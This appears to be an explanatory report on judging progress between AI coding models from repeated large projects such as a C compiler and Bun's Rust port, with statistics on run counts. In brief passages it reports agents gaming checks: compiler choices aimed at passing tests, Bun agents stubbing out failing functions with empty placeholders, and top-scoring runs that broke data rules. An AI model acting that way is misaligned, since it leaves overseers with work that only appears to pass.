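Some developers give the same demanding project to each new model. These projects are often larger or more unusual than benchmark tasks, and other people can usually run the finished software. But developers tend to change the harness, the tests or the prompts between models, and they rarely build the project more than once with each model.

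### A C compiler built by successive Claude models

The best-documented case is a C compiler, a program that translates source code written in the language C into instructions a processor can run. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that he used this project to test the whole Claude 4 series. The early Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 built one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project. In February 2026, Opus 4.6 built one that can compile version 6.9 of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for three processor families. It also compiles large programs such as FFmpeg and the database PostgreSQL, and passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

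Carlini asked for a compiler written from scratch, with no outside libraries, that was compatible with the established compiler GCC and able to compile Linux. He made a few design decisions and left the rest to the model. He doesn't say whether the earlier models received the same text.

For Opus 4.6, he ran 16 agents in parallel, each with its own copy of the code and no internet access. An agent claimed a task by writing a file to a shared folder, did the work, merged its changes with the other agents' and removed the file. A new session then started and picked the next task. No agent was in charge. Over two weeks, the agents went through nearly 2,000 sessions and wrote about 100,000 lines of code, at a cost of just under $20,000.

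Carlini put most of his own effort into the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. He collected test suites, wrote scripts that tried to build open-source programs, watched for the agents' mistakes and added tests to catch them. Near the end of the project, new features kept breaking old ones, so he added automatic checks to stop agents from submitting changes that broke existing code.

Compiling Linux caused a different problem. All 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it separately and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini solved this by having GCC compile most of the Linux files and the new compiler only a random selection. If the resulting system failed, at least one of the selected files had caused the failure. The agents could then look for different bugs at the same time.

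Measuring time to acceptance would leave out all this human work, because it happened before the agents delivered anything. Carlini does not say how many hours he spent on it.

The finished compiler has several limits. On ordinary PC processors, Linux starts booting in an old 16-bit mode, and the code for that phase has to fit in 32 kilobytes. The new compiler's code took up more than 60 kilobytes, so the compiler calls GCC for that phase. Even with all its optimisations on, it produces slower programs than GCC does with none. At the time of Carlini's post, its assembler and linker, which turn the compiler's output into a runnable program, were still unreliable, and he used GCC's for his demonstration. He tried hard to fix several of these problems, but new features and repairs frequently broke something that had worked.

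### How much of the compiler's progress came from the model

The harness and tests almost certainly improved along with the model. Carlini describes teams of agents as a new approach, and he wrote some of the tests in response to mistakes he saw during the project. Unless he reran the older models, they didn't have the same help. The comparison with GCC matters most, because the agents were stuck on compiling Linux until he added it. But he mentions needing it only for Linux, and Opus 4.6 also produced a compiler that could build other large programs. The model probably accounts for much of the improvement, though nobody seems to have published the obvious check, which is to run Opus 4.5 in the final setup with the same $20,000 budget.

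Carlini works for Anthropic, which benefits from reports of rapid progress. Anthropic has published the compiler's code and full history, so outsiders can check what Opus 4.6 produced. There is much less evidence about the earlier models, only two sentences with no scores, costs or number of attempts. Carlini also judged the results himself, although whether a compiler can build a working copy of Linux is mostly a matter of fact.

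Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler system LLVM and now works at the software company Modular, reviews the code as an outsider in *The Claude C Compiler* (Lattner, 2026). He calls the project real progress and compares the result to what a strong undergraduate team might build early in a project. He is impressed that the agents kept a sound overall structure across the compiler's many parts. But he finds nothing new in the design, and several choices look to him like attempts to pass the tests rather than solve the general problem. He expects the compiler to work poorly on code unlike its test suites and says its reported bugs seem to confirm this.

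Lattner also concludes that Claude's training data included LLVM and GCC, and that the model in effect translated large parts of them into Rust. Blocking internet access couldn't prevent that. Opus 4.5 had presumably trained on the same famous compilers, so memorization alone doesn't easily explain why Opus 4.6 did better. Memorization is a stronger reason to doubt that a model would do as well on software with no such predecessors.

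Few other products come with such good tests, either. C has had large public test suites for decades, and GCC can supply the right answer for almost any input. In the invented room-booking example, the company has thirty tests and no existing program to compare its application with. Carlini warns that the agents will solve whatever problem the tests define, so poor tests lead them to solve the wrong one.

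How much Opus 4.6 improved on Opus 4.5 depends on the benchmark. It did far better on Vibe Code Bench, but hardly any better by SlopCodeBench's strict score, which requires a growing program to keep passing its earlier tests. The SlopCodeBench result fits Carlini's trouble with new features that broke old ones. Opus 4.6 may be much better at getting a large program to work, but not much better at keeping it working as it grows.

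### Similar projects with later models

No one appears to have published a repeat of Carlini's project with a later model. The closest substitute is *js262 faceoff*, in which models built an engine for running JavaScript, the main programming language of web pages. Under the same default harness, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65.1%, Opus 4.8 scored 88.9% and GPT-5.5 scored 45.7%. Opus 4.8 therefore had about two-thirds fewer failures than Opus 4.7, compared with 40% fewer on Vibe Code Bench.

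*js262 faceoff* also tried Opus 4.8 in a harness that ran agents in parallel at maximum effort. Its score rose to 92.8%, above that of QuickJS-NG, a mature engine written by people, and it used a quarter as many output tokens as before. In this project, the newer model added 23.8 points and the different harness added 3.9. These figures appear to come from single runs, so neither gain is exact, but the gain from the model is about six times the gain from the harness. This makes it more plausible that the model also accounted for much of the improvement in Carlini's compiler.

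GPT-5.5's engine accepted all six programs in an extra test set without reporting an error, but ran every one incorrectly. Its score alone wouldn't show this fault, and a developer who checked only that the programs started would have missed it.

A repeat is much easier to interpret when the write-up lists what changed. *Efficient LLM-Generated Shuttling Compilers for Complex Trapped-Ion Architectures* (2026) does this for three programs that plan how to move ions inside a quantum computer. Opus 4.7 generated the programs first, and Claude Fable 5 then repeated the whole process with identical prompts. For two of the programs, every input file was identical too. For the third, the prompt mentioned function names that Opus 4.7 had chosen, so Fable 5 had to work out which of its own functions corresponded to them. The two models also developed that program against different randomly drawn test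 cases, although the final evaluation used the same cases for both.

In that study, each model also started each new program from the one it had just written. This keeps the two models' work separate, but the three programs aren't independent evidence, because a model that happens to write a good first program has a better starting point for the next.

### The same games from many models

A developer who wants to see progress rather than measure it can look at the collection by Senko Rašić (2026), in *Vibecode Benchmarks*. He asks models to build the same games in one attempt: a small strategy game, Minesweeper, a flying simulator and a game made of blocks in the style of Minecraft. Anyone can play the results in a browser and read their code. He ran the two newest Opus models in Claude Code at the same effort setting, in July and September 2026, and lists their cost and time:

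| Game | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Flying simulator | $24, 90 min | $11, 46 min |
| Block game | $19, 50 min | $14, 48 min |
| Strategy game | $21, 40 min | $14, 47 min |
| Total | $64, 180 min | $39, 141 min |

The newer model cost 39% less and took 22% less time overall. All the time saved came from the flying simulator, since the other two games together took five minutes longer. Each model built each game only once, so the time difference could easily be luck. The lower cost is more convincing because it appears in all three games.

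On Vibe Code Bench, by contrast, the cost per application rose 71% between the same two models, perhaps because Vals AI's more demanding settings lead Opus 5.5 to do a lot of extra work.

Rašić publishes no scores or repeated builds and doesn't describe how the games differ, so the collection can't show whether Opus 5.5's $11 flying simulator is better than Opus 5's $24 one or just smaller. Visitors have to judge for themselves, and they know which model made each game before they start playing.

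The games were also not all built under the same conditions. Five successive Opus models, from 4.6 to 5.5, have built the strategy game, but Rašić gives no harness or effort setting for the first two and a different setting for Opus 4.8 than for the other two. He had Fable 5 build it from a phone, and some other companies' models from a chat window. Sonnet 5's version includes a fix for a bug he reported, and he had to correct syntax errors by hand in one small model's Minesweeper. Since he publishes the code of every game, later models may also have trained on earlier models' versions.

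Willison describes the kind of difference that Rašić leaves visitors to find for themselves. In August 2026, he gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol the same premise for a game about a team of raccoons who carry out heists. In Fable 5's version, a single raccoon runs around a back yard collecting coins and fish. In Sol's, the player breaks into a museum, frees two other raccoons and steals a golden sardine. Willison thought Sol's game was much better, and it follows the premise more closely.

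Sol's game was playable and impressive, but it also had an obvious bug. One of each raccoon's eyeballs had swollen into a giant black sphere floating over its head, and the agent missed this in its own screenshots. It fixed the bug after two short prompts. The build took 52 minutes and would have cost about $23 at the normal price. The comparison is between two companies' models, with one build each and Willison as the only judge, so it isn't evidence of how much successive releases improve.

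Willison went further in October, writing that AI-generated games had also reached an inflection point. He had just made a strategy game with Claude Opus 5.5 that, unlike his previous experiments, was fun to play. He admits that he did this by telling Claude to make the game a lot more fun. That instruction may partly explain the improvement, and it might have helped an older model too.

### Akka's 65 ports

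Akka, a company that sells tools for building server software, tested many more projects. *We Ported 65 OSS Projects With AI* describes how agents rebuilt up to about 10% of each of 65 open-source programs to run on Akka's platform, then rebuilt ten of the programs completely. The 65 partial rebuilds took 99 hours in total, and the ten complete rebuilds took another 95.

An agent wrote each program's specification as part of the port. It studied the code and stored data, ran the original where its behaviour was unclear, and wrote numbered rules, each linked to the relevant code and a test. It also listed questions on which the original was ambiguous and what it decided for each. The agent could still read the original code while rebuilding the program, so these ports test translation more than building from a specification. Akka acknowledges this and plans an experiment in which the agent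 sees only the specification.

A port counted as finished only when the original program's tests passed on it. Akka also measured what it calls answer parity, the share of benchmark cases in which the port gave the same answer as the original. If the room-booking application already existed, Akka's method would send the same booking request to the original and the port and check that both accepted it or both refused it. Parity averaged 96.8% for the 32 complete applications and about 97.6% for all 65 ports.

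Requiring every port to pass the tests is a sensible way to compare models, because differences in ability then appear as differences in time and tokens. Claude Sonnet averaged 61 minutes per slice and Claude Opus 120, but Opus used about 40% fewer tokens. On a combined measure of steps, time and tokens, adjusted for the size of the original, the two were within 8% of each other. Raising reasoning effort from low to high roughly doubled that measure, but there was no evidence that it produced better ports. InfoQ's *Akka Tests Spec-Driven AI Delivery across 65 Open Source Projects* (2026) reports substantial variation across models, effort levels and types of project.

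The design can't support precise claims about the models, however. Only one model worked on each program, Sonnet on 31 and Opus on 34 different ones. Random assignment would make the averages reasonably fair, but Akka told Claude to choose the model and vary the choice randomly. Akka also dropped the highest effort setting after a few slow runs with Opus, and the harness added checks after each port, which made later ports slower. Akka gives no version numbers for Sonnet or Opus, so the results can't show whether newer models improved on older ones.

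Akka concludes that the model matters less than careful specifications and automatic checks. The company has a commercial interest in this conclusion, because its product provides both and now includes a porting command based on the experiment. The conclusion may still be right, since it fits the large effect of complete requirements in *SWE-Clar*. But Akka didn't run any project without its checks for comparison, and it lists doing so as future work too.

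### Bun's move from Zig to Rust

The largest success among these projects has no comparison with an earlier model. Bun is a widely used program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the language Zig to Rust because Rust prevents many of the memory errors that were causing crashes (*Rewriting Bun in Rust*, 2026). In May 2026, agents using a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 translated all 535,496 lines of Zig (excluding comments) in 11 days for about $165,000. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

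Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, so Sumner also works for the company whose model he used. But other people can test the result, and some already rely on it. In July, Willison examined Anthropic's Claude Code, which includes Bun, and found the names of 563 Rust source files in it. He concluded that the Rust version was already running on millions of devices.

The specification was about as complete as a specification can be. The agents had the original code and were told to change its behaviour as little as possible. Bun's tests are written in a third language, TypeScript, so they worked on both versions. The Linux suite had about 60,000 tests with nearly 1.4 million individual checks, and Sumner reports that nobody skipped or deleted any tests.

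One engineer, Sumner, had a lot to supervise. He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate common patterns, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide for the other agents. He tried the process on three of the 1,448 Zig files before starting on the rest. At the busiest times, about 64 agents were running at once. For each piece of work, one agent wrote the code, at least two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and another made the corrections.

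When something went wrong, Sumner usually changed the agents' instructions instead of repairing the code himself. Early on, agents sharing a folder began to undo each other's work, so he restricted the commands they could use. Later, when he asked them to get the code to compile, some replaced functions that had errors with empty placeholders. He told the reviewing agents to reject workarounds that needed a long explanation, and the problem stopped within hours.

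The port passed every test on all six supported combinations of operating system and processor before Sumner merged it, but it still introduced 19 known regressions, faults that the old version didn't have. In one case, a line of code did necessary work inside a check. The Zig check ran in every build, but the Rust equivalent is left out of the version that users receive, so the necessary work was left out too. Sumner reports that the team has fixed all 19 regressions, and that the new version also fixes 128 bugs present in the last Zig release.

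None of this shows how much better Fable 5 was than its predecessor. Sumner didn't expect the port to work, which suggests he thought earlier models couldn't have done it, but he doesn't report trying one. He also relied on a feature of Claude Code that runs many agents in repeated loops, and says he would otherwise have had to write a harness himself. An older model with the same feature, the same tests and $165,000 might have finished the port, finished half of it or failed.

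Sumner could have run a small comparison with Opus 4.7, which had come out the month before, by giving both models one self-contained part of Bun, such as the code that reads TOML configuration files. Both would have had the same guide, the same review process and the existing tests for that part. Several runs of each would have cost a tiny fraction of what the whole project cost.

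## What one project or a few runs can support

When a developer builds a project only once with each model, as Rašić did with the games, the result depends partly on luck, so a worse model can come out ahead.

### How often the better model loses

Suppose the older model delivers a complete build of the invented room-booking application 50% of the time and the newer one 70% of the time. A developer who runs each model once will see one of these results:

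| Result | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Only the newer model's build is complete | 0.70 × 0.50 | 35% |
| Only the older model's build is complete | 0.30 × 0.50 | 15% |
| Both are complete or both are incomplete | 0.70 × 0.50 + 0.30 × 0.50 | 50% |

Half of these comparisons end level. Of those that produce a winner, 30% favour the worse model.

Statisticians usually accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference between equally good models, and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one. They call the second figure the *power* of an experiment. If p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates and p̄ is their average, the number of independent builds needed per model is approximately

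n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₂ − p₁)².

With success rates of 50% and 70%, this gives

n = [1.96 × √0.48 + 0.84 × √0.46]² ÷ 0.20² = (1.358 + 0.570)² ÷ 0.04 ≈ 93.

The developer would need 186 builds in total. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 cost $6 to $58 per application on Vibe Code Bench. At those rates, the builds would cost about $1,100 to $10,800, not counting human review.

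Large improvements take far fewer builds to detect. If the success rate rose from 10% to 90%, the formula would give about five builds per model, though it is only a rough guide for such small samples.

The typical claim that repair time fell from days to an hour also describes a large improvement. Suppose each model builds the application four times, and every build by the newer model needs less correction than every build by the older one. If the models were equally good, the chance of this would be 1 in 70, because there are 70 ways to choose which four of the eight builds need the least correction. This result would be good evidence that the newer model is better at building this application, unless the reviewers' growing experience caused it. With only one build each, the newer model's build would need less correction half the time even if the models were equally good.

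### Why identical runs differ

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much bug-fixing scores vary by chance. They ran twelve setups ten times each on SWE-bench Verified. Even averaged over the benchmark's 500 tasks, the best and worst scores for the same setup differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. A new model that gains two or three points in a single run may therefore be no better than its predecessor.

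The variation persisted at a *temperature* of zero, a setting that should make a model always choose the likeliest next token. Small differences in how servers calculate can still change a token, and one changed token can affect everything that follows. In one pair of runs, the model wrote the same first 93 tokens, then continued with "Let me search" in one and "Let me check" in the other. In the first run, it searched a single file, put its new code in the wrong place and failed. In the second, it searched a whole directory, found the right place and succeeded.

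Building an application involves many more steps, so two runs have more chances to diverge. Bjarnason and colleagues expect results to vary more on longer tasks, but they didn't test this.

In *WatchPoint* (2026), one model attempted 50 web projects twice. Its score differed between the runs on 27 of them, and 11.5% of the 980 tasks passed in one run but failed in the other. On one project, the score fell from 30% to 0%.

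A benchmark's overall score can hide how much results vary between runs. *AgentLens* (2026) repeated one setup five times on 32 test cases. Sixteen passed in some runs and failed in others, but the overall score had a standard deviation of less than one point on a 100-point scale. Good and bad luck on different cases largely cancelled out, which can't happen when a developer has only one project.

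### Luu's repeated runs

The programmer Dan Luu, in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, reports experiments from 2026 in which early results changed a lot with repetition. He began by testing "caveman mode", which makes an agent write very tersely in the hope of saving tokens. He used GPT-5.5 both with and without it to speed up a piece of code. The average costs were:

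| Runs in each mode | Caveman mode | Ordinary mode |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $12.10 | $23.10 |
| 2 | $12.45 | $40.38 |
| 50 | $17.97 | $24.21 |

After two runs, ordinary mode appeared to cost more than three times as much as caveman mode, mainly because its second run cost about $58. After 50 runs, caveman mode was 26% cheaper. It probably saved money on this task, but a developer who stopped after two runs would have expected a much bigger saving.

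The speed of the finished code varied just as much. Luu scored each result relative to the original, so 1.0 meant no change. The best combination of GPT model and settings averaged 1.055 and the worst averaged 0.986, a gap of 0.069. The standard deviation between runs of GPT-5.5 at a single setting was 0.075. A single run with the best combination could therefore easily score below a run with the worst.

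For measurements like these, a common approximation for the number of runs needed per option, again with 80% power at the 5% level, is

n ≈ 16 × (standard deviation ÷ gap)².

If the best and worst combinations both vary as much as GPT-5.5 did, telling them apart would take about 19 runs of each. Even this is probably too few, because Luu picked them after seeing the results, and luck tends to exaggerate the gap between extremes chosen that way.

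The ranking of models also changed with the task. GPT-5.4 did better than the newer GPT-5.5 on the first optimisation task, at much lower cost, but GPT-5.5 did substantially better at writing a program to play the card game Lost Cities. A short test can also give the opposite result from a larger version of the same job. Claude Opus 4.8 beat the GPT models on the Lost Cities task, but when Luu guided models through a longer project to build a very strong game-playing program, GPT needed less help to stay on track.

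These were quick optimisation and game-playing problems, not finished products, and Luu spent only about 15 seconds writing the prompt for each. He warns against reading too much into the results. They are better evidence that a few runs can mislead than of how much product builds vary. Luu doubts he can learn much from overall rankings of the leading models, except when the differences in capability are very large. The eightfold drop in failures on Vibe Code Bench between Opus 4.5 and Opus 5.5 probably reflects a difference that large.

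*Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026), a more careful study, found that luck affected results by a similar amount. Agents tried to improve a program that predicts flight delays, using a larger and a smaller model from the same family in three harnesses, with 52 runs of each combination. The larger model was better on average, by a difference far too consistent to be chance. But if someone ran each model once, the smaller one would still win 28% of the time. By the same approximation, detecting the difference reliably would take about 21 runs of each model.

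### More runs or more specifications

Repeating the room-booking build makes the comparison more precise for that application, but it doesn't show whether the newer model would have the same advantage on a payroll system or a chess program.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two sources of error. Suppose a tester has T specifications and runs each model R times on every one. Let ω² be the variance of the true gain from one specification to another, and let σ²ₒ and σ²ₙ be the run-to-run variances of the older and newer models. Then

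variance of the average gain = ω² ÷ T + (σ²ₒ + σ²ₙ) ÷ (T × R).

More runs reduce only the second term, while more specifications reduce both.

For an invented example, suppose the gain in the rate of complete builds has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between specifications, so ω² is 0.04, and the two run-to-run variances add up to 0.40. The square root of the formula gives the standard error:

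| Specifications | Runs per model on each | Total runs per model | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 66 points |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 28 points |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 21 points |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 9 points |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 7 points |

After 100 runs of the room-booking specification, the tester knows the gain on that application to within about 12 points, with 95% confidence. The margin grows to about 41 points when the same result is used to estimate the gain on other software. Even an unlimited number of runs of this specification would only reduce that margin to 39 points.

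The true value of ω² is uncertain and can't be estimated from one specification. The gain does seem to vary considerably between kinds of work, as it did between Vibe Code Bench and ProgramBench when moving from Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7.

Two tests of web development can give different results for the same models. Opus 4.8 beat Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 31 points on Vibe Code Bench. In *EvoWeb* (2026), which tests agents on 32 web applications, their grades differed by only 0.001, while each model's grade varied by 0.025 between runs. This may be partly because *EvoWeb* allows only 20 agent turns per request, which could limit a model that benefits from working longer. Running either benchmark more times would not have revealed the other's result.

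*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) finds that when two models attempt the same questions, random variation between runs usually contributes more error than the choice of questions. In one comparison on SWE-bench Verified, the error from the choice of tasks was only about a sixth of the error from variation between runs. That comparison involved two versions of a model trained from the same starting point, on tasks that all involve fixing Python code. The difference between two releases a year apart, building very different products, would probably vary more from task to task. Even at that ratio, 100 runs of one specification would leave about twice the standard error of one run on each of 100 specifications.

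The best combination of specifications and runs depends on how much work and money each requires. With the invented variances, detecting an average gain of 20 points would take about 87 specifications with one run per model, or 24 with five runs per model. The first plan uses fewer runs, but the second is often more practical because writing and checking a new specification usually takes much more human work than repeating a run on an existing one.

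The thirty acceptance tests all check the same build and can fail together, so they don't count as thirty specifications, or even as thirty runs. Miller found a similar problem in a reading benchmark with several questions about each passage. Accounting for the correlation between those questions tripled the standard error.

A company that only needs a room-booking system can ignore variation between specifications and spend its whole budget on repeated builds from its own specification. Wang compares this to a driving theory test with published questions, where all that matters is how well someone answers those questions.

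The measured gap between two models can change with the test data. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka tested the same flight-delay programs on data from a later year, the larger model's advantage relative to the spread between runs fell by half.

### How choosing the task exaggerates the gain

The calculations so far assume that people choose tasks and report results regardless of the outcome, but in practice people mostly publish surprising results. Suppose 100 developers each compare two equally good models on an application that each model completes half the time. About 25 will see the newer model succeed where the older one failed, and about 25 will see the reverse. If mainly the first group writes about it, readers will find about 25 reports of progress, even though the two models are equally good.

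Publishing only the best run causes a similar problem. In the main experiment by Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 10 of 312 runs broke the rules about data, and those 10 included the seven highest-scoring runs. Someone who chose the best run by score alone would have chosen one that broke the rules.

The choice of task can also exaggerate the improvement. Developers tend to save the tasks that last year's model couldn't do and remember its worst failures. If the older model failed a task partly through bad luck, it would probably do better on a second attempt, an effect statisticians call *regression to the mean*. Developers who retry the task only with the newer model will credit it with improvement that the older model would probably have shown too.

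Suppose, for example, that a developer has 50 easy tasks and 50 hard ones. The older model completes 90% of the easy tasks and 10% of the hard ones, and the newer model completes 90% and 50%. The developer runs the older model once on each task and keeps the ones it fails, on average 5 easy tasks and 45 hard ones. The apparent gain then depends on the comparison:

| Comparison | Older model | Newer model | Gain |
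|---|---|---|---|
| The older model's recorded failures against new runs | 0% | 54% | 54 points |
| New runs of both models on the 50 saved tasks | 18% | 54% | 36 points |
| New runs of both models on all 100 tasks | 50% | 70% | 20 points |

A newer model that was no better than the older one would still complete 18% of the saved tasks, because the older model's earlier failures were partly bad luck. Rerunning the older model keeps those 18 points from being counted as progress.

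The remaining 16 points of exaggeration arise because the saved tasks are mostly hard, and in this example the newer model improved only on hard tasks. The 36-point gain is correct for those 50 tasks but too large for the original 100. To estimate the gain on ordinary work, the developer has to choose the tasks before seeing which ones either model fails.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, found related effects in tests of language understanding. They removed the questions that were easy for a particular model, then tested 18 models on the rest. Models built on the same base as the one used for filtering did especially badly, and the ranking of the others depended on which model was used. People were also more likely to disagree about the right answers to the remaining questions. The models were much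 older and the tasks weren't programming, but saved coding failures could have the same fault. Some will have ambiguous specifications, and a newer model might pass those by guessing the intended meaning.

### When a new model seems no different

Choosing tasks that the older model already handles well can hide an improvement. In *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*, Willison (2025) describes using early access to Claude Opus 4.5 over a weekend in November 2025 to work on his database tool, sqlite-utils. The model did most of the work on 20 commits that changed 39 files. When his access ended with a few issues still open, he went back to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and says he kept working at the same pace.

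He concluded only that this work hadn't helped him identify a meaningful difference between the models, not that they were equally good. Both may have been good enough for the tasks. The issues left at the end may also have been easier, or the pace may have depended more on how quickly he could review the code than on the model.

Six weeks later, Willison described Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 as an inflection point. He may have tried harder tasks by then, but he doesn't explain what changed his mind. The two Claude models' scores on Vibe Code Bench fit his first impression better than his second. Neither impression came from repeated runs of the same task, so we can't tell from them how much better the new model was.

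Expectations can also affect such impressions. Max Bittker, whose startup makes training environments for AI models, told Luu that people can easily be amazed by what they think is a new model and then discover that the old one was still running.

Willison's solution is to keep a collection of tasks that current models fail and try them on each new release. He also wants AI companies to publish prompts that failed on the previous model and work on the new one. This is a good way to find new abilities, but a single failure by the old model isn't enough to show that an ability is new, because the same prompt might have worked on a second attempt.

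### What a single success proves

One verified success is enough to show that a result is possible. Carlini's compiler shows that Opus 4.6, with his harness and tests, can produce a compiler that compiles Linux. Wang argues similarly that if a model solved an important open problem in mathematics, nobody would object that the sample was a single problem.

A report of a success should include the number of attempts and any human help. With 20 attempts, even a model with a 5% chance of completing the project would probably succeed at least once.

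Reviewers can learn much more from a single project than whether it passed. Lattner's review of the compiler's code, for example, found strengths and weaknesses that the test results didn't show. Wang notes that human interviewers learn a lot from a few hard problems because they look at how the candidate reached the answer, whereas an automatic test usually records only success or failure.

A newer model's success is more informative if the older model has failed repeatedly. After one failed attempt, the older model's true success rate could still be almost anything. After ten failures in ten independent attempts, we can be 95% confident that it is below 26%.

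Suppose the older model fails all ten of its attempts at a task and the newer model succeeds on its first. If the two models were equally good, the chance that the one success in eleven attempts would be the newer model's is 1 in 11. If the newer model succeeds twice in two attempts, the chance falls to 1 in 66. This is strong evidence that the newer model has crossed a threshold on this task, unless the developer tried many tasks and reported only the most impressive one. Contamination or a better harness could also explain the result.

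### Matching the claim to the evidence

Showing that a model usually builds an application takes repeated successes. Five complete builds in five runs support a success rate above 50% with 95% confidence, and 14 in 14 support a rate above 80%. Precise comparisons are still difficult with so few runs. According to *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026), if two setups each solve a task in 20 out of 20 runs, their true success rates could still differ by up to 16 percentage points in either direction.

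A claim about the *rate* of improvement needs results from more than two releases. Suppose a precise comparison finds that the success rate rose from 50% to 70% in a year. If it keeps gaining 20 points a year, it will reach 90% next year. If each year's models remove 40% of the remaining failures, it will reach 82%. If it keeps growing by a factor of 1.4, it will reach 98%. All three patterns fit the two results exactly. A third release can help rule some of them out, but only if the margins of error are small enough.

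The table gives the minimum evidence for each kind of claim. The figures for detecting a 20-point gain use the invented success rates and variances above.

| Claim | Minimum evidence for one specification | Minimum evidence for a type of software |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do this | One verified success, with the number of attempts and the human help reported | One success shows that some software of this type is possible, but not which other projects are |
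| The model usually does this | Five complete builds out of five for "more than half the time", or 14 out of 14 for "more than 80%" | The same number of successes, each on a different specification chosen at random from that type |
| The newer model improved by this much | New runs of both models under the same conditions, with a margin of error. Detecting a rise from 50% to 70% takes about 93 builds per model | New runs of both models on many specifications chosen in advance. Detecting an average gain of 20 points takes about 24 specifications with five runs per model on each |
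| Models are improving at this rate | At least three dated releases, all rerun under the same conditions, with enough builds of each to give the rate a useful margin of error | The same releases tested on many specifications, hard enough that the newest model is still well below the maximum score |
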